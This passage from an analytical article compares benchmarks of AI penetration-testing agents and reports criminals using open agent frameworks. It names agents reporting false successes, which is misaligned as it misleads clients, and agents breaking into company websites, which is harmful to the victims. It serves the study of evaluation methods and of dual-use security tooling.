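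GOAD may also have become too easy a test to separate the best systems. Happe and Cito compare it to a small company's badly maintained network and say that Cochise's 2026 results leave little room to measure further progress on GOAD. They suggest harder networks with active defenders, fewer weaknesses and more separation between machines.

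## Why published results disagree and what they can show

Published studies disagree about whether VulnBot or PentestGPT is better. Deng and colleagues (2026) found that VulnBot did better on the XBOW challenges with all four models they tried, and in tests by Peng and colleagues it scored 27 points to PentestGPT's 18. But in PentestEval, Yang and colleagues found that without a human operator, PentestGPT succeeded in 31% of its runs and VulnBot in only 6%.

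### Two frameworks in three studies

| | Full XBOW set | Peng comparison | PentestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of PentestGPT | Copilot | Community version that runs by itself | Original with an added execution agent |
| Backbone model | GPT-4o and three newer models | DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2 | GPT-4o |
| Targets | 104 web challenges | 22 of the same challenges | 12 scenarios, most with two to five steps |
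| Tries per target | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Score | Best of three trials | Weighted points over both runs | Share of successful runs |
| PentestGPT's result | 27% with GPT-4o | 18 of 130 | 31% |
| VulnBot's result | 39% with GPT-4o | 27 of 130 | 6% |

With GPT-4o, VulnBot led PentestGPT by 12 percentage points on XBOW but trailed it by 25 in PentestEval, so the backbone model can't explain the reversal. Loyalty to PentestGPT is also an unlikely explanation, because its creator, Deng, co-wrote both the XBOW study and PentestEval, which share four authors.

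Differences in scoring explain only part of the disagreement. Counting the best of several tries raises the score of an erratic system, and VulnBot was erratic in its developers' own tests. But PentestEval's ranking would be the same under best-of-three scoring, because the automatic PentestGPT solved six of the 12 scenarios at least once, while VulnBot had only two successful runs in total and so can't have solved more than two scenarios.

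VulnBot's lead over PentestGPT in the Peng result is at most four runs, which could easily be luck. PentestGPT succeeded in nine of its 44 runs. VulnBot solved only easy challenges, worth two points, and medium ones, worth three, so its 27 points came from between nine and 13 successes. PentestEval's gap of 11 successes to two, out of 36 runs each, is harder to attribute to chance. If the runs were independent, two equally good systems would differ by that much about once in 80 comparisons. Runs on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so chance would produce such a gap more often than that.

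The most plausible explanation is the length of the attacks. Even within the study by Deng and colleagues, VulnBot's lead over PentestGPT shrinks as attacks get longer. Across the four models, VulnBot led by three to 12 points on XBOW, where most challenges take one to three steps. On the 13 complete machines, it led by one machine with three of the models and tied PentestGPT with the fourth. On the GOAD network, it never captured more hosts than PentestGPT and captured one fewer with Gemini 3 Flash.

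Longer attacks also fail for different reasons than shorter ones. Deng and colleagues found that better tooling would have fixed 68% of the failures on XBOW, whereas 79% of those on GOAD came from planning or lost information. VulnBot may be better equipped with tools than PentestGPT but worse at planning. When the researchers gave PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked, its XBOW score rose to 38%, one point below VulnBot's. Yang and colleagues read the PentestEval logs and blamed VulnBot's failures on planning.

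PentestEval also gave every system verified information about the target. This made much of VulnBot's reconnaissance phase redundant and let PentestGPT skip the early work that had stopped it on many Vulhub targets in another study. Step limits may have contributed too. VulnBot's developers limited each of its three roles to five steps in their own tests, and such a limit would hinder a long attack more than an attack on a single web flaw.

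Differences in the software are the hardest to rule out, because each team used a different version of PentestGPT. A bad result for the community version may reflect its automation code more than PentestGPT's design. Settling the matter would require running one fixed version of each framework on both sets of targets, with and without the supplied information, which no published study appears to have done.

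### Solutions in the training data

Published solutions in a model's training data can inflate its score. Peng and colleagues chose the XBOW challenges to reduce this risk, but the challenges had been public for well over a year when the study appeared. XBOW's canary string helps only if model developers use it to filter their training data.

Comparing results on old and new machines with the same difficulty rating is a rough test for contamination. The original PentestGPT completed six of the seven easy machines in its benchmark and four of five newly released easy ones. It completed two of the four medium machines in the benchmark and one of five new medium ones. The lower success rates on new machines are consistent with contamination, but the samples are far too small to rule out chance or a harder batch.

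Contamination distorts comparisons between models more than comparisons between frameworks. A newer model may have trained on solutions that didn't exist when its predecessor was trained, and its higher score will then look like greater skill.

The best remedy is a target that nobody has written about. Yang and colleagues built one of PentestEval's 12 scenarios around a flaw with no public description or exploit. Such targets take a lot of work to build, and each one is useful only until someone publishes a solution. PentestEval needed two certified testers to design its environments and three more experts to check them.

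### Breaking in only on paper

Eight of the 13 frameworks in the Peng comparison reported false flags. Switching to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 didn't eliminate the problem, which Peng and colleagues consider a structural limitation of current systems.

On a client's network, the same mistake could end up in the final report as a confirmed weakness. A second agent with the same backbone model may not catch it, so it is safer to use evidence that no agent wrote. When the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on a defended company network, it scored each model from traffic records, security logs and intrusion-detection sensors instead of the model's own account (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*).

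### Too few runs and too much tuning

Most of the studies are too small to separate frameworks with similar scores. For two systems that each succeed about half the time, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is

√(0.5/*n*),

where *n* is the number of independent runs per system. The Peng comparison had 44 runs per system, which gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Two frameworks would have to differ by about 21 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Detecting a difference of ten points would take about 200 runs each.

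Model fees are not the main obstacle to more runs. Peng and colleagues used more than 10 billion tokens and spent just over $2,500 to produce more than 1,500 logs, or about $1.70 per log. At that rate, 200 runs of each of the 15 systems would cost around $5,000. Reading the logs is much more expensive, but researchers could read a sample and let a program count the flags. They would also learn more from testing new targets than from repeating the same 22, because repetition only makes the scores on those 22 more precise.

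A framework's first published score tends to come from tests on targets that suit it, run by people who know how to configure it. PentestAgent, for example, did far better on its own benchmark than in PentestEval, although PentestEval's longer attacks probably explain much of the drop.

A fairer test would let every team tune its system on one set of targets, then freeze the settings before being tested on another. Giving all the frameworks the same model removes one source of unfairness but can introduce another, because a framework may have been tuned for a different model. CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition swapped places in the ranking when the model was Gemini, so even a well-controlled ranking may hold for only one model.

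### When every target has a way in

Every target in these three studies can be compromised, which may not be true of real systems. This is one reason Deng and colleagues treat benchmark scores as measures of specific technical skills rather than forecasts of real-world performance.

Breakable targets also hide the cost of false alarms. Let *b* be the share of systems with an exploitable flaw, *q* the share of those on which the agent finds it, and *f* the share of sound systems on which the agent reports a flaw anyway. The share of its reports that are true is

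*bq* / (*bq* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Every target in these benchmarks is exploitable, so the false-alarm rate has no effect. Suppose instead that only 5% of a client's systems are exploitable, and that the agent finds 80% of the flaws but raises a false alarm on 10% of the secure systems. Only about 30% of its reports would be true. A benchmark that included some secure targets would expose this problem and also test whether an agent stops when it should.

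### What a success or failure implies about a model

If a new model takes over a practice network when an evaluator runs it in an open framework, public tools are evidently enough to draw out that ability, so other people with the same model and budget could probably do the same. The evaluator should still check how much the framework contributed. When CTFSOLVER exploited the Apache flaw, for example, the working exploit came from its script library, not the model.

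A failure proves much less. Let *s*(*M*, *F*, *B*) be the success rate of model *M* in framework *F* with budget *B*. Someone assessing the risk from a model wants to know the highest value that an attacker could reach with any available framework and budget. A test with one framework *F*₀ and one budget *B*₀ can only show that

max *s*(*M*, *F*, *B*) ≥ *s*(*M*, *F*₀, *B*₀).

The measured rate is therefore a lower bound, and a different framework, a larger budget or another attempt could raise it. A few runs may not even establish the rate for the framework tested. An agent with a 45% chance of success on each run will fail five runs in a row about 5% of the time.

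Booz Allen's test shows that a model with a low score can perform much better when given a framework. Each model first had an attacker machine and issued commands one at a time, with no supporting software. Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80 and was the only model to complete the whole intrusion. CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026) reports that Grok-4.5 scored 49 and Claude Sonnet 13. Booz Allen then gave Sonnet, which had ranked 15th, a framework that connected it to hacking tools and organised its work. With the framework, Sonnet's performance was comparable to Mythos's.

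Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", and that evaluators should consider the model, framework, tools and degree of autonomy together. The firm isn't neutral, because it uses its findings to argue for faster US investment in AI attack and defence, but the academic studies support this conclusion. For example, GPT-5.2 did much better in Codex than in XBow-Competition.

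A fixed framework is still useful for tracking progress. If the framework, targets and budget stay the same, a higher score for a new model is evidence that it is more capable than the old one, even though nobody knows the highest score either could reach. The trend can serve as a warning of a dangerous ability before anyone has found the best way to elicit it.

However, the framework has to be strong. If it loses the crucial finding in every long attack, all models will score zero and the evaluator will see no progress. It also has to suit each new model. An evaluator who relied on XBow-Competition, with its strict stopping rule, would have underestimated GPT-5.2. Updating the framework can fix such problems, but the new results can't be compared with earlier ones unless the evaluator also reruns the older models.

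### How evaluators choose their set-up

Booz Allen leaves the framework out of its main index to measure the model alone, and repeats the measurement as new models appear. This makes models easier to compare, but Sonnet's result shows why the index alone is a poor guide to risk.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) fixes the token budget and the number of attempts. For capture-the-flag tests of models released since August 2025, it averages five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview later succeeded 73% of the time. Because these tasks test skills in isolation, AISI also built a simulated company network where a full takeover takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

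Anthropic has tested its models on simulated networks both with the specialised Incalmo toolkit and with only a terminal. Comparing the two shows what a model can do with the toolkit and whether it still needs it. Deng and colleagues included GPT-4o alongside newer models because most of the frameworks they tested had been designed for models of its generation.

Using two set-ups is probably the most informative way to decide whether a model is safe to release. The evaluator can keep one fixed to follow the trend, and improve the other as much as time and money allow to get closer to the model's maximum performance. A low score in the second set-up does not guarantee safety, but it is better evidence than a low score in a framework that nobody tried to improve.

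### Attackers already use open frameworks

Criminals don't have to follow a benchmark's rules, and they can combine public frameworks with any models they can get. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how they orchestrate their work, and no longer in technical skill. Frameworks do much of that orchestration. But the sample includes only people Anthropic caught, so it may not represent all attackers.

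The best-documented case involves Cairn, an open-source platform where several agents work on a problem together. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen Cairn installations used for attacks and accidentally left exposed. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters investigation by Raphael Satter, describes the most active user, a Chinese-speaking hacker. Starting on September 25, 2026, the hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded against more than 100 companies by mid-October.

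The hacker gave the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions on how to proceed. Fagerland estimated the cost at about $5,000 in model fees, or $50 per successful break-in. The campaign appeared to use both DeepSeek and Claude Code.

Reuters contacted the victims, which matters because agents often report false successes. The appliance maker SharkNinja confirmed a break-in on a standalone product-support site, and two smaller businesses also said they had been compromised. The farm-equipment maker Deere said it had taken remedial action and had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. The success rate of roughly one site in 12 is a rare figure from real websites rather than deliberately vulnerable test targets, but it covers only sites that one hacker chose.

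Google has reported wider use of these frameworks by attackers. Its *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on October 30, describes recent break-ins in which attackers used frameworks such as ARTEX to automate much of the work. Two weeks later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google saw Cairn and PentAGI in activity aimed at a US aerospace organisation and at organisations across Asia. The attack in the title used a different system, which Google's researchers called "exploit_agent".

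A framework that scores poorly on a benchmark may still help real attackers. CyberStrikeAI solved at most one hard challenge in the Peng comparison, yet the security company Kaspersky described a campaign against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America in which attackers used it after their initial break-in and gained control of entire domains. The attackers' tasks were different from the benchmark's, and they could choose their own model and step in when the agents got stuck.

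These cases don't show that every criminal group has adopted the tools. In *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools*, BushidoToken (2026), a blogger who tracks ransomware attacks, has seen smaller and newer groups experimenting with the tools, but not leading groups such as Akira, Qilin and Rhysida. An outside observer could miss some use, especially by careful groups. Even so, governments are treating the problem as urgent. In *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, Otto (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners issued defensive guidance on December 1. Switzerland, Italy and Germany had published similar alerts, which mostly describe familiar attacks carried out faster and on a larger scale.

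### The withdrawal of CyberStrikeAI

ThreatBook, a security company that bought CyberStrikeAI in September 2026, withdrew the open-source version on November 26. It said attackers around the world were using CyberStrikeAI and similar tools at a speed and scale unimaginable until recently. It has removed the code from GitHub and now offers a closed edition only to businesses it has verified. ThreatBook benefits commercially from replacing a free product with one it controls, although that doesn't make its safety concerns false.

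The withdrawal came too late to take the code out of circulation. GitHub users had already made more than 1,300 copies, known as forks, and The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) found that some independent forks were still available. A notice telling people to test only systems they owned or had permission to attack had not prevented misuse.

Supporters of open release can point out that defenders, including organisations that can't afford thousands of dollars for a manual test, can use the same tools to find weaknesses first. Researchers can also inspect the code and check the developers' claims. Peng and colleagues could compare 13 frameworks because the frameworks' code was open. Anyone repeating that study now would have to find an unofficial copy of CyberStrikeAI, and ThreatBook warns that such copies may be unsafe.

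Supporters can also argue that closing a framework does little to hinder attackers. In the Peng comparison, Claude Code and Kimi CLI outscored CyberStrikeAI when given a short prompt. An attacker who loses access to one framework could switch to a coding agent or another open project.

The case against open release is that a ready-made framework saves attackers work and reduces the skill they need. Italy's national incident-response team warned that these tools let even loosely organised attackers reach a level of effectiveness and scale that used to require skilled people. Many criminals wouldn't build a similar system themselves, though a capable one could. Defenders also have to fix every system they are responsible for, often slowly, while an attacker can try thousands of websites and needs only a few to be vulnerable. Cairn was not designed for hacking, according to its author, who has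 no practical way to stop people from using it for that.

Between full release and full secrecy, developers could publish the planner, memory system and test logs but give the collection of working exploits only to verified testers. In tests, verified exploit templates helped frameworks attack known flaws, so withholding them could make the public version less useful for attacks on unpatched systems. But it would also make the published results harder to reproduce, and a strong model might write many of the missing exploits itself. Developers have to decide before the first release because they can't recall copies afterwards.
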